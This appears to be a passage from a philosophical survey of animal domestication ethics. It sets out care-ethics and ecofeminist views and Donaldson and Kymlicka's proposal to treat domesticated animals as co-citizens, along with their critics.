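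With this kind of objection, we can explain what is wrong with breeding hens without the urge to nest so that they will tolerate cages. A welfarist who looks only at how the hens feel has nothing to criticise, but we can still object to the farmer's choice of which birds to breed. The non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom he has wronged, but the same problem arises for people created to love housework, and most of us do not conclude that creating them would be fine.

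Suppose the keeper in version B wants nothing from her hens. She feeds their eggs back to them, gets no particular pleasure from their company, and hatches a few chicks each year only because she thinks a hen's life is worth having. The chicks will still be dependent for life, and they inherit bodies that earlier breeders selected for laying. But this keeper is not trying to make them easier to use, and nobody is using them. Francione would still object, because he thinks domesticated animals do not fit into our world however well we treat them. His objection would then rest only on their dependence and its permanence, and neither seems wrong in itself.

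Hardly anyone breeds animals in this spirit, so an objection to breeding for service would still apply to nearly all farm animals, most of which exist only because people want meat, milk or eggs. Whether it applies to pets is less clear. In Francione's example, people would breed the last two dogs to keep living with dogs, which makes the puppies' company the point of breeding them. But parents also look forward to their children's company, and we don't usually call that a service.

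Breeders also choose traits that are good for the dog. A dog who feared people would be miserable in a house, so a calm temper benefits her as well as her owner, even if the breeder was thinking only of the sale. We might test a trait by asking whether a breeder who cared only about the puppies would have chosen it. Such a breeder would probably choose a calm temper, but not a flat face that makes it hard to breathe.

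## Ecofeminist and care-ethics views of domestication, from 1990

Francione treats a dog's lifelong dependence as a reason not to breed her. Care ethics, a feminist approach to morality dating from the 1980s, treats dependence as an ordinary source of obligation. It holds that people have obligations to particular others because of their relationships with them, and that they learn what those obligations are by paying attention to the one who needs help. Ecofeminism is the view that the subordination of women, animals and nature shares a common logic. Many writers hold both views, but they disagree sharply about domestication. Some think a dairy farm does to cows much of what patriarchy has done to women, while others think training a dog can be a good way for two very different animals to get to know each other.

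### Duties to those who depend on us

The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that moral theorists had concentrated on rights and rules and neglected a way of thinking that gives priority to maintaining relationships. She found this way of thinking more often in women. *Animal Rights and Feminist Theory* (Donovan 1990) extended her idea to animals. Donovan thinks Singer and Regan are too anxious to keep emotion out of the subject. Singer opens *Animal Liberation* with a woman who says she loves animals and then eats a ham sandwich, and he tells readers that he and his wife had never been especially fond of animals. Donovan agrees that the woman was inconsistent, but blames ignorance and habit, which education can correct. She argues that we should not kill or exploit animals because "they do not want to be so treated, and we know that."

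Engster (2006), in *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare*, explains more carefully where such duties come from. Everyone wants to survive and has needed other people's care to do so. In claiming that care, each of us has relied on the principle that people who can help should help, so it would be inconsistent to reject the principle when somebody else relies on it. Engster thinks this gives us duties to all humans, including those who will never be able to help anyone, but not to animals in general, because most can survive without people. Someone who passes a cat drowning in a pond should pull her out, but has no strict duty to do so.

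In Engster's view, a strict duty begins when people make an animal dependent on them. Someone who keeps a cat in a city flat is wholly responsible for her care, while a farmer may owe a barn cat only water on hot days and a warm place to sleep in winter. Engster accepts creating dependent animals as long as people are prepared to look after them, and he approves of keeping pets.

Engster is less sure about slaughter. Killing a healthy animal goes against the aims of caring, but few farm animals would receive any care if nobody ate them, so he thinks reasonable people can disagree. He holds that farmers who kill animals should first give them a happy life of reasonable length, which for chickens means at least a couple of years. The keeper in version A, who kills her hens at three, would meet this standard.

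Engster bases the duty of care on the claim that we contradict ourselves if we make an animal's survival depend on us and then refuse to provide for it. That duty seems to still cover the three-year-old hen, since she depends on her keeper as much as she did the week before, and killing her ends the care completely. The point that farm animals would otherwise never have existed repeats the larder argument, and it is no stronger here.

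### Noddings and the rat

The American philosopher Nel Noddings, whose book *Caring* (1984) made care ethics into a full moral theory, took a narrow view of our obligations to animals. She held that caring is complete only when the one cared for responds to it. A family cat responds, so the family has obligations to her, and a hungry stray at the door has a similar claim. A rat asks for nothing and runs away. Noddings would not torture a rat but would shoot one cleanly. She also ate meat, which Donovan calls arbitrary given her fondness for her pets.

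If obligation needs a relationship of this kind, pets get strong protection and farm animals almost none, because few people ever meet the animals that produce their food. Most people already behave roughly this way. *Nonhuman Animal Ethics* (Spaić and Vojnović, 2025) cites surveys in which 97% of American pet owners count their pets as family and 84% of Europeans say farmed animals deserve better protection, although demand for cheap factory-farmed products remains strong. People also tend to rate the animals they eat as less sentient than their pets.

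Spaić and Vojnović try to extend care from the animals close to us to those we don't know. Someone who reflects on their care will see that a stranger's lamb caught in barbed wire needs help as much as their own would, and can imagine the needs of animals they will never meet. Spaić and Vojnović base the duty to care on dependence because basing it on vulnerability would make people responsible for nearly every wild animal that might starve or meet a predator. They also argue that the duty doesn't require the animal to have rights, just as someone may have a duty to look after a garden their late parents left them without the garden having a right to be looked after.

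This improves on Noddings, but it relies more on a general principle and less on attention to a particular animal. Sztybel, reviewing a collection of feminist writing on animals, objects that care theorists who distrust abstract principles have no way to enlarge the circle of care. Feelings alone may not enlarge it. Scotton (2017), in *Duties to Socialise with Domesticated Animals*, cites research in which people were about as willing to accept experiments on companion species as on others, and proposes that people befriend farmed animals, for example at sanctuaries.

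Dependence can explain what a keeper owes the hens she already has, but not whether she should hatch more. Ecofeminists have said more about the second question.

### What women and farm animals have in common

*Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), by the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood, gives the most detailed ecofeminist account of how a dominant group comes to think of a subordinate one. The dominant group relies on the others' work but treats it as background. It exaggerates the differences between the two groups and defines the others by what they lack. It also values them only for their usefulness and treats them as all alike. A Victorian husband might have thought of his wife's housework this way, and an egg company may think this way about its hens, which produce everything it sells but appear in its accounts as equipment.

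The American writer Carol Adams had already compared the treatment of women and animals in *The Sexual Politics of Meat* (1990). Adams calls the animal behind a piece of meat an "absent referent". A cow disappears first when someone kills her, then when a butcher cuts her into pieces with names like "sirloin", and again when people use her as a metaphor, such as when an abused woman says she felt like a piece of meat. Adams thinks pornography involves the same steps of turning someone into an object, dividing her up and consuming her. Curtin's *Toward an Ecological Ethic of Care* (1991) quotes her conclusion that "feminism is the theory and vegetarianism is part of the practice."

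Curtin was unsure how strong a connection Adams meant. Adams might mean only that feminists and animal advocates should be allies, or she might mean, more strongly, that nobody can consistently oppose one kind of oppression and support the other. The stronger claim needs an argument that animals are victims of injustice, because two practices can have a similar structure when only one of them is wrong. Gardeners, for example, value lettuces for their usefulness and treat them as all alike without wronging them.

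Even if animals are victims of injustice, comparing them with women does not settle whether domestication must end. When feminists attacked nineteenth-century marriage laws, which gave a wife's wages to her husband, most wanted to change the terms of marriage, and few concluded that men and women should stop living together. Donovan's list of practices feminists should reject includes meat, fur, hunting, rodeos, circuses and factory farms, and she wants zoos redesigned or closed. She does not mention keeping pets, and she dedicated the essay to her dog Rooney.

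### Milk and eggs

Ecofeminists have a stronger case against domestication when they discuss reproduction. Adams calls milk and eggs "feminized protein" because farmers get them by controlling the reproductive systems of living females. In *Thinking Like a Chicken*, Davis (1995) says she was well into her thirties before she realised that a cow gives milk only because someone keeps making her pregnant. The farmer decides when she gets pregnant, usually through artificial insemination, and takes the calf away so that people can have the milk. A junglefowl lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year and tries to raise chicks from them. Breeders have bred her descendants to lay about 300, which takes so much calcium from their bodies that many develop weak bones.

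Davis, who founded the American group United Poultry Concerns, returned to the subject in *Are Feminists Right to Resist Comparison with the Females of Other Species?* (2018). A woman who worked on a farm for breeding hens had written to a Maryland newspaper to complain that people who defended chickens were threatening her job and her ability to support her daughter. She called the hens "mean" because they pecked her arm when she collected the eggs. Davis observes that the woman failed to see that the hens, like her, were protecting their young.

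Dairy and egg farming are wrong partly because of the suffering and killing, which other theories already condemn. To see whether ecofeminists add anything, suppose a dairy farmer leaves every calf with its mother, takes only the spare milk and never kills any of the herd. She still has each cow inseminated every year so that she has milk to sell. Making a woman pregnant on someone else's schedule would be monstrous, however well she was looked after, chiefly because she had not agreed to it. A cow cannot agree or refuse in that sense, so the comparison is weaker than Adams and Davis make it sound. But a cow can struggle against being restrained, and the pregnancies still strain her body.

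The purpose of the control also matters. If a vet gives a cow contraceptives because another pregnancy would injure her, the vet controls the cow's reproduction as completely as the farmer does. Most of us would object only to the farmer, who uses the cow's body for his own ends. If all control of animals' reproduction were wrong, Francione's proposal would be wrong too, since preventing births in every domesticated species would take more control than any farmer has ever had. The objection should therefore be to controlling a female's reproduction for somebody else's benefit. This objection applies to nearly all dairy and egg farming, but less clearly to the keeper in version B, who decides which eggs will hatch, if her main aim is to keep the flock small enough to look after.

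### Callicott's tables and chairs

Davis's essay partly replies to an environmentalist argument that farm animals hardly count. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), Callicott called domestic animals "living artifacts, but artifacts nevertheless". He thought it made almost as much sense to speak of the natural behaviour of tables and chairs as to complain that factory farms frustrate the natural behaviour of chickens. He contrasted farm animals with enslaved people, who could still live on their own and so could be held only by constant force, and with caged cheetahs, which are also captives. He argued that breeders have made cows, pigs, sheep and chickens docile, stupid and dependent, so it is meaningless to talk of liberating them.

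In a passage reproduced by the blogger KBJ (2009), Callicott denounces factory farms for turning organic processes into mechanical ones. He does not think the animals' pain is the main problem, because wild animals suffer as much from hunger, cold and disease.

Davis first replies that Callicott has the facts wrong. When researchers released domestic chickens on an island off the west coast of Scotland, the birds formed small groups, foraged by day and roosted together at dusk. The hens hid their nests and defended their broods. Davis also cites a 1994 Swiss report which found that hens on intensive farms still repeatedly go broody, despite a common belief that breeders had removed the urge.

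Callicott's own essay supports her. He imagines that if people turned their livestock loose, most of the animals would die, but the survivors' descendants might become leaner, hardier and smarter, as mustangs have. This potential to adapt distinguishes livestock from objects such as chairs.

Davis also replies that people owe more, not less, to an animal they have weakened. She describes Viva, a crippled hen she found in an empty shed after the owner had sent the rest of the flock to slaughter. Viva could hardly walk, but she learned after one bad experience to keep off bare floors, and she peeped back when Davis talked to her. Breeders had made chickens of her kind grow too fast for their legs. If Callicott's description fits any chickens, it fits these. But a company whose waste injures a child does not owe the child less because the injury left the child weaker. Davis's reply to Callicott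 seems clearly right, but it does not show that breeding dependent animals is always wrong, since many are not injured by their dependence.

Davis also suspects that contempt for farm animals is connected to contempt for women. Our culture admires whales and wolves, which seem wild and free, and looks down on animals whose lives seem tame, boring and "cowlike". This may explain some environmentalists' attitudes, but Callicott's argument about artefacts could be good even if his motives were bad, so it needed a separate answer.

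In *'Back Together Again' Again*, Callicott (1998) calls his earlier essay "infamous" and rejects many of its conclusions. By then he thought that old-fashioned family farms could treat animals as members of the mixed community and still slaughter them painlessly. He nevertheless favoured compulsory vegetarianism, mainly because livestock take up land that wild animals could use.

### Taylor on dependence and disability

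The American artist and writer Sunaura Taylor, who is disabled and uses a wheelchair, argues in *Beasts of Burden* (2017) that both sides misunderstand dependence. Callicott gave dependence, along with stupidity, as a reason to think less of farm animals. Francione does not think less of them, but he still treats their dependence as a reason for them not to exist, a view that Donaldson and Kymlicka also attack. Taylor points out that people have long said similar things about disabled humans. But everyone depends on others, and the people we call independent mostly rely on help that nobody notices, such as roads and running water.

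Taylor argues that needing help gives nobody else a right to exploit you, and that powerful people have often used others' dependence to justify ruling them. This is a reply to defenders of small farms, who sometimes argue that since farm animals need us, we may as well eat them.

Someone who denies that disability is a defect can still object to breeding chickens that cannot walk. Taylor attributes her own disability to military pollution of the groundwater in Tucson, Arizona, where she was born, and she can oppose the pollution without thinking that her life is a mistake. In the same way, we can value Viva's life and still condemn the breeders.

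Taylor also draws on the disability movement's idea that independence depends on how much say a person has over the help she gets, not on how much help she needs. Activists have argued that a woman who needs someone to dress her every morning is independent if she decides when she gets up and what she wears. This gives Francione's critics a better reply than pointing out that babies are dependent too. A dog needs help all her life, but some dogs have a good deal of say over their walks, their company and where they sleep, and others have none.

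### Using animals without reducing them to their use

Plumwood agreed with Adams about factory farming but rejected the idea that nothing with moral standing may ever be used or eaten. After surviving a crocodile attack in northern Australia in 1985, she came to think that humans are food for other animals, just as other animals are for us, and that this takes nothing away from anyone's dignity. She argued that a strict ban on use would give animals the special status that humans had claimed for themselves but still exclude plants and the rest of nature.

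Plumwood thinks using someone is wrong when we treat them as nothing more than a resource. We constantly use other people without doing this. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but she knows that he has a life of his own, and she would be horrified if the company chained him to the wheel. A keeper who eats her hens' spare eggs might likewise recognize that the hens have lives of their own and object to their mistreatment.

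The distinction seems right about eggs but much less convincing about slaughter. A driver used by a passenger is still free to go home at the end of his shift, whereas slaughter ends the animal's life. Plumwood's crocodile does show that a being can be food and still have dignity, but the crocodile had no duty of care to her and could not have lived on plants. A farmer has usually promised the animals protection, at least implicitly, and has other things to eat.

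The American theorist Donna Haraway defends working relationships with animals. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003) and *When Species Meet* (2008), she writes about competing with her Australian shepherd, Cayenne, in agility, a sport in which a dog runs an obstacle course at a handler's direction. Haraway dislikes seeing dogs as furry children who exist to provide unconditional love, because this demands a lot of the dog and ignores what dogs are like. In training, a handler has to learn what her dog notices and enjoys, and has to be honest and consistent enough for the dog to trust her signals. Haraway thinks dog and handler each then acquire a claim on the other's attention and respect.

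Haraway does not extend this defence to the poultry industry. In her chapter on chickens, she describes birds bred for such large breasts that many cannot walk or stand, and reports that chickens given a choice prefer food containing painkillers.

Haraway makes a good case that work can enrich a dog's life. The case depends on the dog being able to affect what happens, for instance by refusing a jump or losing interest, and on the handler noticing. But breeders selected shepherds for generations to pay attention to people, so Cayenne's eagerness shows that she enjoys the work, not that the breeders treated her ancestors well.

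### When care goes wrong

Care can coexist with killing and almost total control, and it is often sincere. Engster repeats a story from the philosopher Rita Manning, whose sister and brother-in-law raised a pig, named him and treated him like a pet, then slaughtered and ate him. They never raised another. Many husbands loved the wives whose property they legally controlled, and kind nurses have worked in institutions where disabled residents could not choose when to go to bed. To judge domestication, care ethicists need a way to tell when care has become corrupt.

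The carer's feelings cannot be the test, since the couple seem to have been fond of the pig. Meeting the animal's needs is not enough either, because the hens in version A have everything they need until the morning they die. Engster himself accepts that care ethics cannot settle the question of slaughter without arguments about rights or welfare.

In *Entangled Empathy* (2015), Gruen thinks people are already involved in animals' lives and should try to improve these relationships rather than end them. Her method, entangled empathy, uses both feeling and reasoning. A carer uses what she knows about the species and the individual animal to imagine its situation from its point of view. She then returns to her own point of view and checks whether she has projected her own wishes onto the animal, as a lonely man might if he assumed that his solitary cat wants company. Finally, she asks what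 the relationship requires of her.

This suggests a test that also fits what Donovan, Taylor and Haraway say. Care is corrupt if nothing the animal does could change the carer's plans when changing them would disadvantage the carer. Suppose a hen in version B paces along the fence. A good keeper will move the fence unless she has a reason to leave it that concerns the hens, such as a fox on the other side. Ignoring an animal's protest is not always corrupt, just as a parent may rightly hold a struggling toddler still for an injection that benefits the toddler. The keeper in version A may have attended closely to a hen for three years, but when she picks the hen up to kill her, she has already decided that the hen's struggling will not count.

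One weakness of the test is that the keeper usually applies it to her own conduct. The woman on the Maryland farm saw the hens pecking every day and took it as bad temper, and her wage depended on collecting the eggs. Someone who doesn't profit from the hens would be a better judge of what they want.

The other weakness is that a keeper can pass the test by breeding hens that never go near the fence, because she then has no protest to ignore. The philosopher Sara Ruddick, whose work on mothering Donovan draws on, may have part of the answer. She thinks that good mothers regard excessive control as a fault and accept that their children will grow more separate from them. If a mother took a pill in pregnancy that made her daughter permanently obedient, she would have an easier time looking after her but would find out much less about what her daughter wanted. If it would be wrong to take the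 pill, we have some reason to object to breeding hens for docility, even though the hens would not be suffering and their keeper might be devoted to them.

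## Domesticated animals as co-citizens, from 2011

A keeper who alone judges what her hens want may get it wrong, especially if she sells their eggs. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose to remedy this by making the hens her fellow citizens. Kymlicka was already known for his work on the rights of cultural minorities, and the book applies similar ideas to cows, dogs and chickens.

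### From basic rights to membership

The argument has six main steps.

1. Every sentient animal has basic rights, such as rights to life and liberty, which nobody may override for the benefit of others.
2. Individuals also have further rights, which depend on the society they belong to.
3. By domesticating animals, people brought them into human society, bred them to depend on human care and closed off other ways of living, at least for now.
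4. Domesticated animals are therefore already members of this society, but as a caste that exists to serve the other members.
5. When a society has brought in a group as a subordinate caste, justice requires it to make them full members.
6. Citizenship is the legal form of full membership, so domesticated animals should be citizens.

Step 1 is as strict as Regan's theory. Under it, killing a baboon for its organs would be wrong even if they could save five people (Grandjean 2014, *Political Animals?*). This step alone would end the meat industry, animal experiments and the commercial pet trade, and Francione would agree with nearly all of it.

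Step 2 is familiar from human politics. In a 2014 interview, reposted by NonZeroSum as *Between the Species; An Interview with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, Donaldson and Kymlicka give the example of a Canadian visiting Sweden. Nobody there may kill or torture her, but she can vote and claim subsidised job training only in Canada. Animals' rights beyond such basic protections also depend on their relationship with people. Wild animals would govern their own territories, which *Zoopolis* calls sovereignty. Squirrels, rats and other undomesticated animals in towns would be denizens, with a right to stay but no part in a shared scheme of cooperation. Only domesticated animals would be citizens alongside humans.

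Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) argue in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* that domestication also makes shared citizenship feasible. It relies on animals that can trust people and communicate with them, and people could not share a society in this way with animals that can't, such as spitting cobras.

Kymlicka and Donaldson's main example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou hurt his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, because retired oxen would go on eating and emitting greenhouse gases without ploughing to offset this. An abolitionist would say the college should never have put them to work. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the work could have been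 part of a fair arrangement, if the oxen liked it and the college had treated them as it would treat any other injured worker.

### How an animal could take part

In 2001 the political philosopher Brian Barry remarked that nobody, not even the most fervent animal liberationist, thought animals were suited to political rights. GREEA's *Animals and Human Political Rights* (2017) includes the abstract of a paper in which Donaldson disputes this.

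According to Bailey's (2013) review of the book, *Zoopolis*, citizenship does at least three things. It gives someone the right to live in a country, makes their interests count when the government decides what is good for the public, and lets them help make the rules. A newborn baby has the first two but will not exercise the third for years. So even if animals could never take part in politics, they could still be citizens in the way babies are.

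Donaldson and Kymlicka think animals can do more than this through dependent agency, the capacity to express and pursue one's own good with the help of others who know one well. The idea comes from work on disability. A man with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to discuss where he wants to live, but he may relax in one house and cry in another. A sister who has known him for forty years can explain to the authorities what this means. Animals give similar signs. Researchers in Budapest have found that people can tell apart barks that dogs make in different situations.

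An interpreter can also misread an animal, or lie. Green Mountain College said Bill and Lou would be better off dead because moving to the sanctuary would be too stressful for them. Kymlicka and Donaldson reasonably regard this as bad faith. But they admit the case raises a problem, because animals cannot correct anyone who speaks for them, and the people who know a farm animal best are usually the ones who profit from it.

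Part of their answer is to give animals real alternatives and watch what they choose. Bailey reports that they distinguish micro agency from macro agency. A hen has micro agency if she can choose between two perches in a henhouse someone else planned, and macro agency if she can affect whether she lives with people at all, and on what terms. The keeper in version B of our example might open a gate to a second field with its own shelter, and see over several months which hens moved there and which came back. Kymlicka and Donaldson expect that, given such chances, most horses would spend less time with people and many dogs would want more.

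The method works less well for hens bred to be docile, who might stay beside the keeper even if every gate were open. Donaldson and Kymlicka would also give animals much more control over mating, so people would no longer choose each generation's temperament to suit themselves. That could address the cause of this problem, but it would take many generations, and until then a hen's contentment would be weaker evidence than it looks.

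### What citizenship would require

Citizens have to learn how to live with others. People could teach a dog not to bite or jump up, as long as they did it without violence and the rules helped every member of society, dogs included, to flourish. People now punish animals for small nuisances while ignoring the far greater burdens they impose on animals. Once an animal has learned the rules, she should be able to share public space. Restrictions on her movement would need a reason such as safety, and people would have to give her enough room and variety for a good life.

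The state would also have to make it a crime to harm animal citizens, and protect them from fire, flood, disease and predators. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, officials told residents to leave their pets behind, and many refused to go. American law now requires emergency services to prepare to rescue pets, but not animals on farms or in laboratories. On medical care, Kymlicka and Donaldson mention that Animals Count, a small British party, proposed a National Health Service for animals at the 2010 election.

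Animals could work if the work suited them. Sheep could graze around solar panels, and a sheepdog could look for sheep that had wandered into danger. They would have a right to safe conditions and to disability and retirement benefits. Kymlicka and Donaldson reply to abolitionists that having nothing useful to do is also a kind of exclusion, as disabled people have found when others kept them out of jobs for their own protection. It seems plausible that a border collie would feel excluded without work, but less plausible that a hen would.

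Animal citizens would have a right to reproduce, but Grandjean notes that their responsibilities to their offspring and to other citizens would limit this right. Francione objects that if dogs have such a right then so do billions of cows and chickens, and a vegan world "would be overrun by animals". The limit answers this in principle, but a hen cannot decide how many chicks to have, so people would have to apply the limit for her. If five of our twenty hens each hatched ten chicks, there would be fifty more birds by the end of the summer. To prevent this, the keeper would have to take most of the eggs away.

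Finally, someone has to represent the animals. Grandjean mentions an authority that would make sure local and national governments considered their interests. Such a body might stop a council from building a road through the hens' field, or at least make it find them another field.

### Eggs from citizen hens

Citizenship rules out slaughter, but people may still use what an animal produces if this is compatible with her full membership and with a good life on her own terms.

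Wool is the easier case because most modern sheep have fleeces that keep growing, so they may overheat if nobody shears them. Shearing a sheep is a form of medical care, and she loses nothing if somebody knits with the wool. Breeding her lambs for even heavier fleeces would be different because it would make them less comfortable in order to supply more wool.

Eggs are more difficult because about half of all chicks are male, and a cockerel would be a citizen too. Suppose the keeper in version B hatches about five chicks a year and every bird lives to eight. She will have roughly twenty hens and twenty cockerels, and many of the cockerels will need separate quarters because they fight. As invented figures, suppose also that each bird costs £45 a year and each hen lays an average of 180 eggs a year over her life. The flock then costs £1,800 a year and lays 3,600 eggs, which is 50p an egg.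 If the keeper could kill the male chicks, each egg would cost 25p. Testing eggs for sex before they hatch could reduce the cost, but eggs would still be more expensive than they are now, even before vet bills.

The keeper would also have to let a broody hen sit on eggs at least sometimes, and choose healthier lines that lay fewer eggs. Someone who doesn't benefit from the eggs should check how the keeper interprets the hens' behaviour. If these conditions are met and the keeper takes an egg that a hen has laid and walked away from, the hen does not seem to lose anything.

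Francione disagrees, arguing in the essay on Abolitionist Approach that people cannot use eggs or milk without harming animals, and that this kind of political theory is just another way to keep exploiting them, if on a smaller scale. He is right about nearly all the eggs people eat today. In this flock, the hens are harmed by the bodies earlier breeders gave them, and taking their eggs does no further harm. But selling the eggs would tempt the keeper to breed hens that lay more, which is a good reason to be wary of any business based on this exception.

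### Whether abolitionism demeans dependent people

*Zoopolis* calls Francione's objection to dependence "morally perverse". Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that if lifelong dependence makes an animal's existence regrettable, the same should be true of people with severe disabilities. In the interview that NonZeroSum reposted, they say that people who want domesticated animals to die out often describe them as slavish, diminished versions of their wild ancestors. They reply that nobody thinks a human has less dignity than a crocodile because the crocodile gets by alone. In their view, dignity is lost when others respond to dependence with mockery, abuse or neglect, not through dependence itself.

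Francione replies that he does not value dependent humans or animals any less, because he thinks every sentient being has an equal right not to be used purely as a resource. He argues that human dependence is different because a disabled person belongs to a society that has decided to care for its vulnerable members, and has rights she can enforce if the care becomes abusive. He also repeats that people made animals dependent on purpose. And we already try to prevent dependence among humans, and to help dependent people live as independently as they wish, without thinking any less of them.

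The last reply has some force. Seat belt laws prevent many people from becoming paralysed without insulting anyone who is. But a seat belt protects someone who will exist anyway, whereas Francione would prevent dependent animals from existing. A closer comparison would be a campaign to stop people with an inherited disability from having children, which many disabled people would find demeaning even if the campaigners assured them of their equal worth.

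His point about legal protection is weaker. Animals lack enforceable rights only because people have not given them any, and Donaldson and Kymlicka propose giving them some. If the objection is that a dog has nobody to take her side against a cruel owner, citizenship with independent representatives would at least partly answer it.

The point about purpose is better, and his opponents partly accept it. *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, by the legal philosopher William Edmundson, quotes a 2013 passage in which they say it is wrong to induce dependency, as people did through selective breeding. This raises the question of why it is acceptable to produce another generation of dependent dogs. They could reply that letting two dogs mate is different from designing a dependent animal. A breeder who pairs dogs to get obedient puppies is still doing what earlier breeders did. But if two dogs choose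 each other and their community looks after the puppies, nobody has made the puppies dependent in order to control them. This reply would justify letting some dogs reproduce, but it would not justify most of the pet trade.

### The comparison with freed slaves

Steps 4 and 5 rely on a comparison with human castes, mainly with slavery. When the United States abolished slavery, justice required it to make the former slaves full and equal citizens, not to send them to Africa or ensure that they had no descendants. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that letting domesticated animals die out would similarly evade the demands of justice, since it would end the injustice by getting rid of its victims.

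Francione also compares animals with slaves, but only to point out that both have been legal property. He objects that a freed slave can run her own life and has changed only in legal status, while a freed pug is still an animal that breeders have remade to depend on people. *Zoopolis* says that slavery too changed its victims, including their cultures, bodies and hopes. Francione calls it "breathtaking" to liken this to the change from wolf to dog, and thinks the comparison arguably racist, particularly from writers who accuse him of prejudice against disabled people.

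He is right that the two changes are very different, and the comparison would be better without that claim, but the argument doesn't need it. If an institution has for decades made residents with severe cognitive disabilities work unpaid on its farm, and the state closes the farm, the state cannot dismiss the residents on the grounds that they are unable to live alone. They have a claim to a home, care and some say in their lives, in the society that used them. Because these residents are dependent for life, the difference between a pug and a freed slave doesn't matter here.

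The example supports membership for animals already alive. Francione would care for them too, though without calling them citizens. We can learn little from the example about breeding, because nobody bred the residents for the farm. Freed slaves had the right to have children, and those children were citizens, but the history of slavery is no guide to whether dogs have a comparable interest in having puppies.

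### Whether animals can have responsibilities

Grandjean argues that the theory misunderstands citizenship, which involves responsibilities as well as rights. To have a responsibility, someone must know the rule and be able to answer for breaking it. Animals cannot meet these conditions, because they are innocent in a way that no training will change. *Zoopolis* denies cats any right to food that involves killing other animals, because citizens must respect each other's basic liberties. Grandjean asks whether the law should then treat a cat who kills a mouse as a criminal. Holding animals to duties they cannot understand does violence to them, but nothing is left of citizenship if they are exempt from all duties.

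Kymlicka and Donaldson answer that following a rule does not require thinking about it. Bill and Lou were strong enough to crush a student against a wall, but everyone trusted them to be careful. Dogs in city parks learn to leave joggers and picnics alone. People also behave well mostly through habits that they rarely examine. Most of us leave a neighbour's bicycle alone without first considering the arguments about property.

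This shows that animals can behave like good citizens, but Grandjean was asking whether they can be to blame when they don't. An ox who treads on someone's foot is not guilty, and neither is a small child or an adult with advanced dementia, yet the child and the adult are still citizens. Grandjean allows for those who are at least potentially able to answer for themselves, which covers the child but not someone with a severe disability from birth. Unless he would exclude that person, full responsibility cannot be a condition of citizenship.

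It would be clearer, though, to stop talking about animals' duties. A rule that keeps a dog from biting limits what other citizens must put up with, and people can justify it without supposing that the dog owes them anything. Similarly, people can keep a cat indoors at night to protect mice without blaming her for hunting them.

### Whether animals need citizenship

Edmundson grants that animals have rights and that people owe domesticated animals more than they owe wild ones, but he doubts that citizenship adds anything. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue from unjust breeding to membership, from membership to citizenship, and from citizenship to duties of care. Edmundson thinks they could argue directly that unjust breeding creates duties to make up for it. Animals would need trustees to enforce those duties, but the law already appoints trustees for people who are not citizens.

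He also imagines an American from Boston who has lived in London for years, has many British friends and obeys all the rules. He argues that this does not entitle her to become British, and asks why a Boston terrier should be different.

One answer is that the Bostonian came by choice and has another country to return to. If the British had brought her over as a child, made her work and left her unable to live anywhere else, she would have a strong claim to citizenship. But this supports Edmundson's main point, because her claim would then come from what the British had done to her, and hardly at all from her friends and good behaviour.

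A better answer is that membership affects what the duties are. People can discharge a debt for a past wrong by paying compensation, and afterwards they can run society as they like. Citizens have a lasting claim that society should exist for their benefit as much as anyone else's. Kymlicka and Donaldson complain that researchers on pig welfare typically assume that people will eat pigs, and then look for the least stressful way to keep them. Someone who regarded pigs as fellow citizens would first ask whether the pigs wanted anything to do with people. A trustee could ask this too, if the law required her to. So Edmundson may be right that animals could get everything they need without being called citizens, if their trustees' instructions were as demanding as citizenship would be.

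### The dog and the pigeon

In *Cosmozoopolis*, Cochrane (2013), who thinks that animals' rights depend on their interests, objects to giving some animals more rights because of the group they belong to. He argues that theories that do this repeat the faults of nationalism among humans by denying outsiders rights they ought to have and giving too much weight to the rights of insiders.

Suppose a dog and a pigeon lie injured in the same street, and treating either would cost £50. Under this theory, the dog is a citizen with a right to medical care, while people's main duty to the pigeon, a denizen, is not to harm it. Their pain may be equally bad, so it seems unfair to treat only the dog. The categories are also hard to apply. City pigeons largely descend from birds that people once kept, so one could argue that society brought them in too and then abandoned them.

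In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), Cochrane proposes that human representatives speak for all sentient animals, including wild ones, in democratic bodies from the local to the international. Assemblies of people chosen by lot could select these representatives. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum also rejects limiting citizenship to domesticated animals. She writes in *Response to Alasdair Cochrane* that if having enforceable rights makes someone a citizen, then all sentient animals are "citizens of our world".

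In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) argue that belonging to a particular community is important. They later add that a community can develop its own rules only if it is fairly stable and knows who its members are. They also insist that outsiders have rights and that communities must treat each other fairly.

Both sides seem partly right. A parent may pay for her own child's music lessons and not a stranger's, but she shouldn't step over an injured stranger on the way to the lesson. Similarly, people may owe dogs training, company and a retirement that they don't owe pigeons, because they made dogs need these things. But that difference is a poor reason to leave a pigeon in pain when a vet is there to treat it.

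### Later work and the people who write the rules

Donaldson and Kymlicka's second book on the subject, *Animals and the Right to Politics*, came out in December 2025. In an interview in *Doing Politics with Animals*, Meijer asks Donaldson what has changed since *Zoopolis*. Many critics had thought that political agency required an intention to change institutions, which animals presumably lack. Donaldson now says that animals have political agency if they act in ways that assert what matters to them and so affect how their group lives. She and Kymlicka also now speak of wild animals' "self-government" instead of their "sovereignty", because some readers took "sovereignty" as a defence of the modern nation state.

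Donaldson and Kymlicka's favourite new example is a troop of olive baboons. After tuberculosis killed the dominant males, the survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative. Young males who joined from other troops learned to behave the same way, and the change outlasted all the original survivors. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that animals can make political choices, and that humans who merely act on their behalf treat them as wards. Cochrane (2026), in *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, is more sceptical, because animal groups are often violent and it is unclear whether their members accept anyone's authority in the relevant sense. Even if the baboons did make a political choice, it concerned how they lived with each other and gave them no power over people.

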